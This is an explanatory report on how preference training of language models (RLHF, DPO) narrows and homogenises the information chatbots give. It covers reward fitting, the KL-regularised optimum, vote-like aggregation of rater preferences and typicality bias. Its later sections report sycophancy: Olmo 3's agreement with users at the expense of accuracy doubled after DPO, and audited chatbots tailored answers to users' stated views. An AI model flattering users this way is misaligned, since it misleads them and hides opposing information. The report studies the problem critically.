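# How preference-trained language models select and homogenise the information people receive

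## How preference training works and how narrowing is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to answer requests helpfully. Much of this further training is preference training, in which a person or another model judges which of two or more answers to a request is better, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the better one more probable. Preference training helps turn a text predictor into a usable assistant, but it may also narrow what the assistant tells people. If the judges keep favouring one kind of answer, a model that could have answered in many ways may come to use only a few, and the topics, views or sources that the judges like less may become rarer in its answers.

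In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, about four in ten said they use chatbots to search for information (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

### From text prediction to preferred answers

Training starts with a base model, which only predicts how a text continues. Given a question, it may produce an answer, more questions or an imitation of a forum argument, since all of these follow questions on the web. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute publishes the training data and intermediate versions of each model. The smaller Olmo 3 base model trained on about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

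Everything after this point is called post-training. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which developers pair requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Other models now write many of these examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before answering, contains about 2.3 million examples from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning can therefore narrow a model's answers before preference training begins, because the model picks up the habits of the people or models that wrote the examples.

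Preference training comes next. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps.

The developers begin by collecting comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same request, y and y′, and choose one.

They then fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score r predicting how much raters would like it. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring y depends only on the gap between the two scores:

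P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores predict an even split. A one-point lead for y predicts that raters will choose it 73 per cent of the time, and a two-point lead 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Because each answer gets a single score, the model cannot distinguish disagreement between raters from indecision within each rater. If 80 per cent of raters firmly prefer y and 20 per cent firmly prefer y′, the fitted gap is about 1.4 points. The gap is the same if every rater is nearly indifferent and picks y four times in five.

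Reinforcement learning is the last step. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the stage before. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's. The KL penalty keeps the model from producing strange text that happens to score well, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. By their analysis, this is low enough for a modest majority preference to become a near-certainty in the trained model.

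Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same theoretical end point without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. For each recorded pair it maximises

log σ( β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)] )

The two ratios measure how much more or less probable each answer has become since the start of training. The objective improves as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the other's, so the change in the model's own probabilities serves as the reward. DPO needs only a fixed file of answer pairs, so it takes less compute and is simpler to run.

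### Who or what makes the comparisons

Training on "human feedback" often no longer involves a person comparing two answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the DPO data for Olmo 3. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The labels depend only on which model wrote each answer, so nobody judges these pairs. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and a further 10,000 cover conversations of several turns.

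*Olmo 3* (2025) explains the reasoning behind the strong-against-weak pairs. Further fine-tuning on the large model's reasoning made Olmo 3 Think worse, but the same text became useful when paired with poorer text, because the contrast provided a training signal that imitation no longer did. The drawback is that the contrast also includes every other difference between the two models. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

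Commercial developers collect preferences from both people and models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection" and safety work. Anthropic also has Claude produce training data from its constitution, a document describing how the model should behave, including rankings of possible responses. In an earlier version of this method, Anthropic used AI feedback instead of human feedback to choose the less harmful of two outputs.

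Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a program to score responses, so raters' tastes play no part. For a mathematics problem in the Olmo 3 pipeline, the program compares the model's result with the known answer and returns 1 or 0. For code it runs tests, and for instructions such as a required format it checks each constraint. This training can still narrow a model, since one reliable way of solving a problem may displace others that also work. The Olmo 3 developers also drop the KL penalty at this stage so that the model can move further from its starting point.

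In practice, preference training overlaps with the reinforcement-learning stage that follows it. About a fifth of the reinforcement-learning prompts for Olmo 3 Think, and nearly three in ten for the Instruct version, are general chat. For these prompts, a language model scores the quality of each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes against a reference answer and sometimes without one. This closely resembles preference training. A study that compares a base model with a finished chatbot therefore measures the effect of post-training as a whole, which includes fine-tuning, preference training and this reinforcement learning.

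### From the model to the reader

Preference training changes the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers to a question. In mode collapse, one answer or a handful has nearly all the probability, and other acceptable answers have almost none. The user sees only one answer, sampled from these probabilities. If an argument appears in 30 per cent of the answers the model would generate, a user who asks once has a 30 per cent chance of seeing it. Sampling settings also affect which answer appears; lowering the temperature, for example, favours answers that were already likely.

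Many systems also retrieve documents before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) used a common version that took the top 20 search results on a topic, selected the paragraphs closest to the user's request, and gave the model up to 1,000 tokens of them. The search engine's ranking determines which pages are available, and the model's training can then affect only what it takes from them. A one-sided answer from an AI search tool may therefore have little to do with preference training. Such answers reach many people, as six in ten US adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries that search engines show.

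Finally, the reader may skim the answer, ask a follow-up question or open a source. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that, across 27 markets, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original. These self-reported figures suggest that about half of the people who get news from chatbots mostly rely on the chatbot's account.

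A finding about one link is, by itself, weak evidence about the next. For example, training could halve the variety of a model's answers without making a person who asks one question and reads one answer any worse off.

### Selection, homogenisation and three kinds of variety

The word "narrowing" covers two different complaints. Selection means that some topics, views or sources become more common and others less common. Homogenisation means that answers become more alike. Either can occur alone. Suppose 70 per cent of a base model's answers support a policy and 30 per cent oppose it, and training reverses the shares. The answers are as varied as before, but most now oppose the policy. Or suppose a model's answers used to argue for one side or the other at random, equally often, and after training every answer presents both sides equally. The answers are now alike, but there has been no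 selection because each side still gets equal space overall.

Variety has at least three meanings in this research. Output diversity is how much one model's answers differ when people ask it the same question many times. Between-model similarity is how alike different models' answers are. Within-answer breadth is the number of distinct claims or viewpoints in a single answer.

These can give opposite results. Suppose a thousand people ask whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and there are three good arguments on each side. Model A gives everyone the same answer, with all six arguments. Model B picks a side at random for each person and gives the three arguments for it.

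| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers in circulation | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that two readers get different answers | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| Arguments each reader sees | 6 | 3 |
| Sides each reader sees | 2 | 1 |
| Distinct arguments across all readers | 6 | 6 |

Model B has the higher output diversity, but each answer gives its reader only one side. Asking again helps, but a reader who asks three times still has a one-in-four chance of seeing only one side. Model A scores at the bottom on output diversity but informs every reader well. A researcher who pools the arguments that all thousand readers received and counts the distinct ones finds no difference between the models.

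High similarity between models can do harm even when each answer is broad, and inspecting a single answer cannot reveal that harm. Suppose there is a seventh argument and Model A leaves it out, so none of its thousand readers sees it. If every rival chatbot gives the same answer, asking another one does not help, and everyone who relies on chatbots misses the argument. If the models differed, some readers would see it and could pass it on.

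### Baselines

Answers are narrow only relative to a baseline. Researchers use four main baselines, and their choice can change whether the answers count as narrow.

Comparing a chatbot with its own base model comes closest to isolating the effect of training, because the two share an architecture and pretraining data. But nobody would want to consult the base model, and part of its variety consists of mistakes and digressions, so losing some of that variety does no harm. Sampling settings also complicate the comparison. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 to keep the comparison controlled, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0.

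Comparing a model's output with human writing measures the model against a crowd. A thousand essays by a thousand people will usually differ more than a thousand answers from one model, but a reader who would otherwise have read only one of those essays would not have seen that variety. Human writing is also becoming less independent of the models. Slocum and colleagues cite work that found words common in ChatGPT's output became far more frequent in academic papers after its release.

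Public opinion is a suitable benchmark for a model's answers to questions of value. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which four options get 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. A model that puts 99 per cent of its probability on the first option badly misrepresents the public's views. Models should not match public opinion on factual questions, because they would repeat popular misconceptions as often as people believe them.

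Web search is used as a baseline for what a person might have consulted instead of a model. Wright and colleagues use the first 40 Google results for each topic, which is more than people are likely to read but fairly represents what they could find. Their results show how much the choice of baseline matters, because most model families had become more varied over successive releases, but all were still less varied than search.

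### Measuring how much answers differ

One common measure is embedding distance. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two answers is 0 when their embeddings, treated as arrows, point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Karouzos and colleagues take 16 answers to each request and average the distance over all 120 pairs. They also report the Vendi score, which turns the same similarities into a count that ranges from 1, if all 16 answers are identical, to 16, if they have nothing in common.

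Embedding distance can show when answers differ in subject or treatment. It is less good at detecting disagreement, because arguments for and against road charging share a subject and much of their vocabulary. On a set of questions about contested values, Olmo 3 Think's answers had moved close together by this measure, but a classifier trained to detect contradiction still rated them as contradicting one another more often than agreeing. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real range of stances or incoherence. They warn that statistical spread does not guarantee a range of perspectives, since a model could lose viewpoints while keeping the spread, or appear collapsed while keeping the viewpoints that matter.

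Counting claims gets nearer to what a reader learns. Wright and colleagues put 200 differently worded requests about each topic to a model, use another model to split the answers into separate claims, and group claims that imply each other. They then compute the Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure ecologists use for species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that falls in group i. The sum is the entropy of the distribution, and exponentiating it gives an effective number of equally common claims. Take four claims with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first contributes 0.25 to the entropy and each of the others 0.23, which makes 0.94, and e^0.94 is about 2.6. The model makes four claims, but it is only as varied as one that makes 2.6 claims equally often. With equal shares the result would be exactly 4. The scale is easy to read, since a model with a score of 200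 is twice as varied as a model with a score of 100.

A sample of 1,000 claims may include all of a repetitive model's distinct claims but only a small fraction of a varied model's, so comparing samples of equal size understates the varied model's diversity. Wright and colleagues therefore estimate coverage, the share of a model's output that belongs to claims already seen. The estimate relies mainly on how many claims have appeared just once. If 100 claims appear once and 50 appear twice in a sample of 1,000, coverage is about 90 per cent. They then trim the samples to the same coverage before comparing models.

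One limitation of the method is that it pools claims across many answers, so it would rate Model A and Model B above as equally varied. An automated check put the rate of missed matches in the grouping at about 14 per cent, and each missed match makes a model look slightly more varied than it is. The measure also does not account for accuracy, so an invented claim adds as much to measured variety as a sound one.

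### Good and bad narrowing

A fall in diversity can be an improvement. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right on 56 per cent of attempts and the finished Think model on 93 per cent, so much of the variety that disappeared was error. Developers also want to remove abuse and dangerous help, and about 12,000 of the 200,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think use prompts from safety datasets. Favouring the majority view can also help when raters are careless. In one widely used preference dataset, raters disagree with each other 37 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error, which a majority vote would filter out.

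The same leaning does harm where people disagree for good reasons, because readers then almost never see minority views. It also does harm when the favoured answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave lower accuracy than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception.

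When answers can be checked, researchers can separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues measure diversity both across all of a model's answers and across only the correct ones. If only the first measure falls, the model has lost variety among its mistakes, whereas a fall in the second means it has stopped producing some correct answers. Answers to a question like the road charge can't be checked this way, so someone has to judge which of the lost answers were worth keeping.

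## What the training objective predicts

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. Given the reward for each answer, the reference model and β, it is possible to calculate how often a perfectly trained model would give each answer. At the settings developers commonly use, this calculation predicts a severe narrowing of the range of answers. Real training departs from the calculation in several ways, and the calculation covers only how often the model gives each answer, not how much a single answer contains.

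### The optimum

Written out as a sum over all possible answers to a request, the objective is

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Now define a target distribution

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and putting the result back into the sum turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every model. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π\*. Training therefore moves the model towards one fixed distribution, π\*, which is also DPO's target.

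Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

Training multiplies the odds by a factor that depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that the same formula for π\* also gives the model closest to the reference model, as measured by KL divergence, among those that reach a given average reward. But the objective does not require a model to cover the full range of acceptable answers, and it can be satisfied with a few high-scoring ones.

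### How a split among raters grows

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers y₁ to y₂, the reward gap is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the raters' odds. The factor in the ratio above is then

( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power at β = 0.1, and to the hundredth at β = 0.01. Slocum and colleagues prove this and give the example of an 80/20 split. The raters' odds are 4 to 1, and 4 to the tenth power is about a million, so at β = 0.1 the majority's answer gets 99.9999 per cent of the probability. The table applies the formula to other splits, for two answers that were equally probable in the reference model.

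| Raters who prefer the answer | Its share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

An answer can get most of the probability without being the favourite of most raters. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to more than two answers, assuming that a single set of scores can describe the raters' preferences. If four answers are the favourites of 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent of raters, the leading one gets about 75 per cent of the probability at β = 0.1. In their survey on income inequality, the leading option has 55 per cent support and gets 99.996 per cent of the probability.

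The formula also predicts that different models will become more alike. Suppose one developer's reference model favours y₁ by ten to one and another's favours y₂ by the same ratio. If both developers fit rewards to the same 80/20 split and use β = 0.1, both models will give y₁ more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Shared raters, or shared habits among raters, could therefore make models similar even if they started out very different.

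The same calculation applies to rater preferences that have nothing to do with an answer's merits. If raters' liking for familiar wording or for agreement adds 0.1 to an answer's reward, its odds are multiplied by about 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift in raters' condition could change the trained model's odds in this way through the reward model, but adds that nobody has measured the size of the effect in a real RLHF system.

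### Reward gaps, ties and the type of penalty

The exponential applies even when the rewards don't come from raters. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate the effect at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. If two answers start out equally probable and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up over 10^43 times as likely as the other.

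When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their ratio is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are normal in training on checkable answers, where every correct answer scores 1. Suppose a reference model gives a common correct answer 30 per cent of the time, a rare correct answer 2 per cent and wrong answers 68 per cent. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives the common answer about 94 per cent of the time and the rare one about 6 per cent. The rare answer is three times as frequent as before because wrong answers have almost disappeared, but the common answer is still fifteen times as frequent as the rare one, just as it was in the reference model.

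In practice, training can make a rare answer even rarer than the objective predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random whole number that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Because the rewards were equal, the optimum would have kept the model's starting ratio of 1s to 2s. But across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured at the start. Unless the model almost never wrote 2 to begin with, training narrowed its answers further than the objective required.

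Training can make a rare answer more probable if it earns a higher reward. Two answers end up equally probable when the rarer one's reward exceeds the other's by β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the other was in the reference model. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, an answer with a reward of 1.0 competed with an answer that had a reward of 0.75 but was nearly seven times as probable in the reference model. The formula puts the crossover at β ≈ 0.13, and the simulated model switched to favouring the higher-reward answer between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. A low β therefore helps a rare answer that raters clearly prefer, but makes a rare answer very improbable if raters like it even slightly less than its rival.

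Many researchers expected the direction of the KL penalty to matter a great deal. KL divergence is not symmetric, so KL(π ‖ π_ref), known as reverse KL, differs from KL(π_ref ‖ π), or forward KL. Reverse KL has a reputation for concentrating on one peak of a distribution, and forward KL for spreading over all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this reputation comes from fitting simple shapes, such as a single bell curve, to data with several peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match a distribution with many peaks under either penalty. With forward KL the optimum becomes

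β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant slightly or greatly above the highest reward, depending on β. Equal rewards again preserve the reference ratio, and a weak penalty again favours the highest scorers. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, published at ICLR 2026, concludes that under common settings both penalties tend to concentrate on a single high-reward region. The strength of the penalty, the scale of the rewards and the reference probabilities matter more than its direction.

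### Where the pressure comes from

Researchers attribute the loss of diversity to different parts of the training objective. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as limiting that loss. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point to the reference model. These accounts are compatible because they describe different ranges of β, the weight on the KL penalty.

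With no penalty, a model maximises its reward by always giving the highest-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues note that a 51/49 split among raters would then become 100/0 in the model's answers. A weak penalty leaves most of this pressure towards a single answer in place.

However, the KL penalty is an awkward way to preserve variety, because a single coefficient, β, controls two incentives. The negative of the KL divergence equals the entropy of the trained model plus the average log-probability of its answers under the reference model. The first term rewards spreading probability over many answers, and the second rewards giving answers that the reference model makes likely. Raising β to 1 would restore the raters' shares only if the reference model were neutral between the answers, and it would make the penalty for departing from that model ten to a hundred times stronger. Some altered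 objectives control the two incentives separately.

Xiao and colleagues focus on β = 1, where the reference model's preferences carry over in full. If raters split evenly between two answers and the reference model favours one by 99 to 1, the trained model also favours it by 99 to 1. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear. This happens even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly, so better reward modelling cannot prevent it. Nor does replacing KL with other divergence measures from the same family.

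Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer one answer to another, but the reference model produces the other answer 99 times as often. The trained model gives the preferred answer 4 per cent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. A β of about 0.23 would reproduce the raters' 80 per cent, but the right value differs between pairs of answers. Changing β mostly exchanges one source of bias for another.

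Xiao and colleagues also looked for such lopsided reference models in practice. They sampled pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that length may explain part of this. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks roughly exponentially as the text gets longer. Two answers can therefore make the same point but have very different probabilities because one is longer. A viewpoint's probability is the sum over every wording that expresses it, so a 99-to-1 gap between two texts is poor evidence of a 99-to-1 gap between two views.

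### Reward fitting as an election

When raters disagree about many answers, the fitting procedure has to combine their comparisons into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the procedure ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all the rivals. In an election, this amounts to giving each candidate points according to their place on each ballot.

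Borda count can pick a different winner from majority rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Counting every pairwise win gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though a majority put blue first. If green, which nobody ranks first, were removed, blue would win by three votes to two.

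*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that Borda count favours consensus candidates, which here are answers that many people find acceptable, and can give too little weight to an intense majority preference. It also notes that adding options similar to existing ones can change the winner. In standard RLHF, the fine-tuned model generates the answers that raters compare, so its tendencies partly determine which answers they can choose between. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give the highest-ranked answers. Without a KL penalty, RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda count, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains.

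Pairwise comparisons also do not measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The chatbot could mention the Pell Grant, US federal aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of customers find this information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, while for the other 20 per cent it is worth +10. Including it brings an average benefit of 1.2 per person, but four in five raters prefer the answer without it. At β = 0.1, the trained chatbot would mention the grant about once in a million answers. Preference training nearly eliminates the topic because the people who need it are outnumbered, even though nobody judged the information to be bad.

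Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because comparisons do not record how strong a preference is. They caution that giving more weight to intense preferences would help the low-income students but could also give influence to whichever group holds the most extreme views. They show that Borda count generally ranks answers in the same order as average benefit when disagreement is only noise that affects all answers alike.

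The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Results differ under other assumptions. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that reward fitting can violate majority preferences even when every pair gets the same number of comparisons, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that RLHF's optimum can miss an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative. But *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that RLHF does respect majorities if a single person judges each comparison. Unlike voters, who see every candidate, raters see only a tiny sample of the possible answers, and the reward model estimates scores for the rest.

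### One reward for conflicting groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that fitting one reward model to comparisons from groups with different preferences averages those preferences, weighting each group by its share of the data. They also prove a lower bound on how far a language model trained with this reward falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

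They call this an impossibility result, but part of it is unavoidable because no single model can be ideal for two groups that want opposite things. Their first experiment is more informative because one model could have satisfied both groups. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews using comparisons in which 80 per cent of raters preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. Short, positive reviews would have suited everyone, but the trained model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

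In a second experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences. They varied the sizes of the groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
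| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when the majority outnumbered the minority by only two to one, the reward model did no better for the minority than guessing, which would be right half the time. At ten to one, it did worse than guessing. The effect on the finished chatbot was milder. Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B with these rewards and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. With equal groups, the trained model won 56 per cent of comparisons by one group's standards and 52 per cent by the other's. At ten to one, it won 55 per cent by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. The test used only 50 prompts and simulated people, so the exact figures are weak evidence, but the model did worse by the minority's standards when the groups were unequal, while still winning many of those comparisons.

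### From the optimum to a trained model

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) proves that every answer with some probability in the reference model keeps some probability at the optimum, since an exponential is always positive. The paper concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. This guarantee is of little practical use to a reader. With an 80/20 preference split and β = 0.1, someone would have to ask about a million times to expect to see the minority's answer once.

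A more serious objection is that developers do not reach the optimum. They train for a limited number of steps on limited data, and often stop early to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias, though it cannot remove it while the target is biased. The figures for a given β also assume that rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale. A developer who divides the rewards by ten before training at β = 0.1 gets the same optimum as with the original rewards at β = 1, so β alone does not determine how strongly training sharpens the answers.

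In GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments, training fell far short of the near-total concentration that the formula gives for small β. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with a reward model, using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and tested it on creative questions. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The average number of distinctly different answers went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, which is within the margin of error, and variety in wording rose. The formula is better at predicting the direction of training's effect than its size in a particular model.

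Some of the sharpening is useful, because it filters out careless ratings. If raters pick the worse of two answers by mistake 20 per cent of the time, a model that reproduced their split would give that answer to one user in five. Slocum and colleagues found that standard DPO did better on easy and medium maths problems than versions trained to keep more variety. The more varied versions did better only on hard problems, when the model had many attempts. But a single score cannot distinguish disagreement caused by carelessness from disagreement caused by different values, so the objective sharpens both.

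The optimum also depends on the request. A student who tells the admissions chatbot that money is tight has made a different request, and raters may strongly prefer an answer to it that covers the Pell Grant. The formula therefore doesn't predict that users can no longer steer the model, but it does predict narrow default answers, which users depend on when they don't know what to ask for.

### Answers that contain several views

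The theory treats each answer as a single item, however many views it contains. If raters like answers that set out several views, the same sharpening will make those answers more common.

In the earlier example of a city that might charge drivers to enter its centre, suppose 55 per cent of raters support the charge and 45 per cent oppose it. The model can argue for the charge, argue against it, or present both sides. Assume that the three answers are equally probable in the reference model and that raters compare each pair equally often. In the first case, all raters rank their own side's answer first, the two-sided answer second and the opposing answer last. In the second case, one rater in five on each side prefers the two-sided answer to their own side's. The table gives each answer's Borda count and its share of the trained model's output at β = 0.1.

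| Answer | Borda count, first case | Share of output | Borda count, second case | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the charge | 55% | 75% | 49.5% | 5% |
| Against the charge | 45% | 5% | 40.5% | under 1% |
| Both sides | 50% | 20% | 60% | 94% |

If a fifth of the raters prefer balance, the two-sided answer becomes dominant, because each side prefers it to the other side's argument. The model in the second case produces less varied answers than the model in the first, but nearly all its readers see both sides.

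Sharpening also affects the content of the two-sided answer. If 55 per cent of raters prefer a version that omits a technical argument about traffic on the surrounding roads, and the two versions were equally probable before preference training, 88 per cent of the two-sided answers will omit it at β = 0.1. How broad an answer readers get therefore depends on what raters reward within an answer as well as on which side raters favour.

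## What raters and reward models favour

The formula for the optimum shows how training magnifies differences in reward, but not which answers earn higher rewards. Raters' choices largely determine that, so the model learns any preference that raters share, even one that has little to do with the quality of an answer. The two shared preferences that most narrow the range of answers are for familiar text and for answers that agree with the user. Reward models also have biases that don't come from raters.

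### Familiar text

People tend to like what they have met before, and they find a statement more convincing when it is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters bring these tendencies to their work. They call the result typicality bias, a preference for familiar, predictable text among answers that are otherwise equally good. They measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives to the text, and write the reward, leaving aside noise, as

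r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity.

The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness scores, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The fitted weight was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with another base model, GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other would be rated more helpful about 59 per cent of the time.

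Answers matched on correctness can still differ in other qualities. Clear, well-organised writing is probably both more predictable and more helpful, so part of the weight may reflect good writing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets without matching on correctness. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. The tendency was weakest in a set of summaries compared by people and stronger in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 judged, so replacing people with an AI judge does not remove it.

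Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

With typicality bias, training raises the probabilities of equally useful answers to a power greater than 1, which favours whichever answer was already the most common. Without the bias, these answers would keep the ratios they had in the reference model. For example, if three equally useful answers have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the reference model, and α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the shares and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of answers, by the Hill-Shannon measure, falls from 2.8 to 2.3.

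The fitted weights cannot go straight into the formula, because the fit used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For answers of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the sum. With β = 0.1, the exponent would then be only about 1.03. Using α = 0.57 directly would instead give an exponent of 6.7, and the leading answer in the example would take about 97 per cent. The scale of the rewards is also uncertain. The weights describe which answer got the higher score on HelpSteer's rating scale, and another developer's reward model may spread its scores more widely or more narrowly.

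The data are therefore good evidence that raters lean towards predictable text, but they do not show how much this narrows the range of a chatbot's answers. The ICML 2026 version of *Verbalized Sampling* gives typicality bias "a central role in mode collapse", which is a stronger claim than these measurements support. The paper's other main evidence is that changing the prompt recovers much of the lost variety, but this does not establish why the variety was lost.

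### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic model selects information to match the view the user has stated. In the example of the city that might charge drivers to enter its centre, a sycophantic chatbot gives supporters the case for the charge and opponents the case against. A researcher who pools the answers finds both sides well represented, even though each user reads only one. Asking the chatbot again does not help, because the user's stated view stays the same, whereas readers of Model B, which picked a side at random, might get the other side by asking again. A researcher who puts only neutral questions to the chatbot will miss the effect altogether.

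In an early audit, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) turned 333 opinionated tweets on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism into messages and sent them to five chatbots. On average, the chatbots agreed three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.6 to 6.2. Two of the five were small, older dialogue models, so preference training probably doesn't fully explain the agreement.

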